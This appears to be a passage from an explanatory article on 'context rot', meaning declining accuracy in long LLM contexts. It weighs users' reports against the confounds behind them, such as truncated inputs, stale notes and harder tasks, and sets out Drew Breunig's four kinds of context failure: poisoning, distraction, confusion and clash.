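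Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how people work. The user embedding-shape splits any job that would take more than 15% to 20% of the context window, and so has few chances to see a long session go well. Another user, faeyanpiraat, loaded about 750,000 tokens of code and documents into Opus 4.8 for a large reorganisation, used the remaining space for the edits, and reported good progress. The first approach fills the context with attempts and corrections, while the second fills it mostly with current material. Based on Liu's experiments, the second kind of context should do less harm per token. wood_spirit, a commenter who builds agent software, reached a similar view from practice, and blamed wrong turns left in the context more than its size.

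Others avoid long contexts in the main conversation. bob1029 lets the main conversation use only tools that start another agent and return its result, and reports that the other agents can use 50 million tokens in a day while the main conversation stays below 100,000.

### Why complaints are weak evidence

Nobody in the thread ran the same task at a short length for comparison. qsera described the argument as people tossing coins independently and then fighting over the results. Long sessions are often long because the task is hard or has already gone wrong, so they would end badly more often even without context rot. People also tend to give better models harder work, so their complaints can stay the same while the models improve. Bolwin pointed out that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 split text into smaller tokens than earlier versions, which makes token counts hard to compare.

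Users also seldom know what text reached the model. The clearest case is the Gemini app, whose chats may keep only a small part of the advertised million-token window. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) also reports that some users say AI Studio, Google's site for developers, provided the full window, which would suggest that the limit comes from the app and not the model.

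In January 2025, Willison asked a small Qwen model, advertised with a million-token context window, to describe about 63,000 tokens of code. It seemed to describe only the last file. The log showed that only 2,048 tokens had reached the model, because that was the default limit in Ollama, the program running it. Without the log, the result would have looked like severe context rot.

Coding tools can also cause problems that look like context rot. Several people in the thread told Bolwin to look for outdated instructions or notes that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Others complained that Opus saves incorrect notes, which then cause mistakes in later sessions. Anthropic also found faults in Claude Code itself in April 2026, and users who encountered them in a long session could easily have blamed its length.

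### How the problems have changed

*The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) gives a more systematic account, from an October talk. Drew Breunig, who is editing a handbook on the subject and co-founded a company in the field, sorts the failures into four kinds. In context poisoning, an error gets into the context and the model keeps returning to it. In distraction, the context grows so long that the model relies on it too much and neglects what it learned in training. In confusion, irrelevant material affects the answer. In clash, parts of the context contradict each other.

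Breunig's favourite example of poisoning comes from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model played an old *Pokémon* game as a test. In the 1996 version, the player must give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. Gemini was playing the earlier version but wrongly concluded that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it. Neither a larger context window nor better retrieval would have helped, because the agent was accurately recalling a mistaken goal.

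Only distraction depends mainly on context length. Poisoning resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, which reasoning largely removed on their simple task. Confusion and clash depend on what people and harnesses put into the context, and these may be getting worse as agents take on more. The abstract of Breunig's November 2026 QCon San Francisco talk, *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures*, describes instructions that pile up as developers patch one mistake after another, until the whole set fits only an ageing model. When the developer switches to a newer model, the old patches can do harm. Agents that manage their own contexts add more instructions.

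The abstract also states that quality declines long before a million-token window is full. GPT-5.5's MRCR scores are consistent with this for tasks that can tolerate only small losses. But Breunig expects the difficulty to last mainly because people, who have no context window, also struggle to give each other clear and consistent instructions. That reason has little to do with attention or training. On that view, developers would still have to decide what to tell an agent even if models stopped losing accuracy as context grows.
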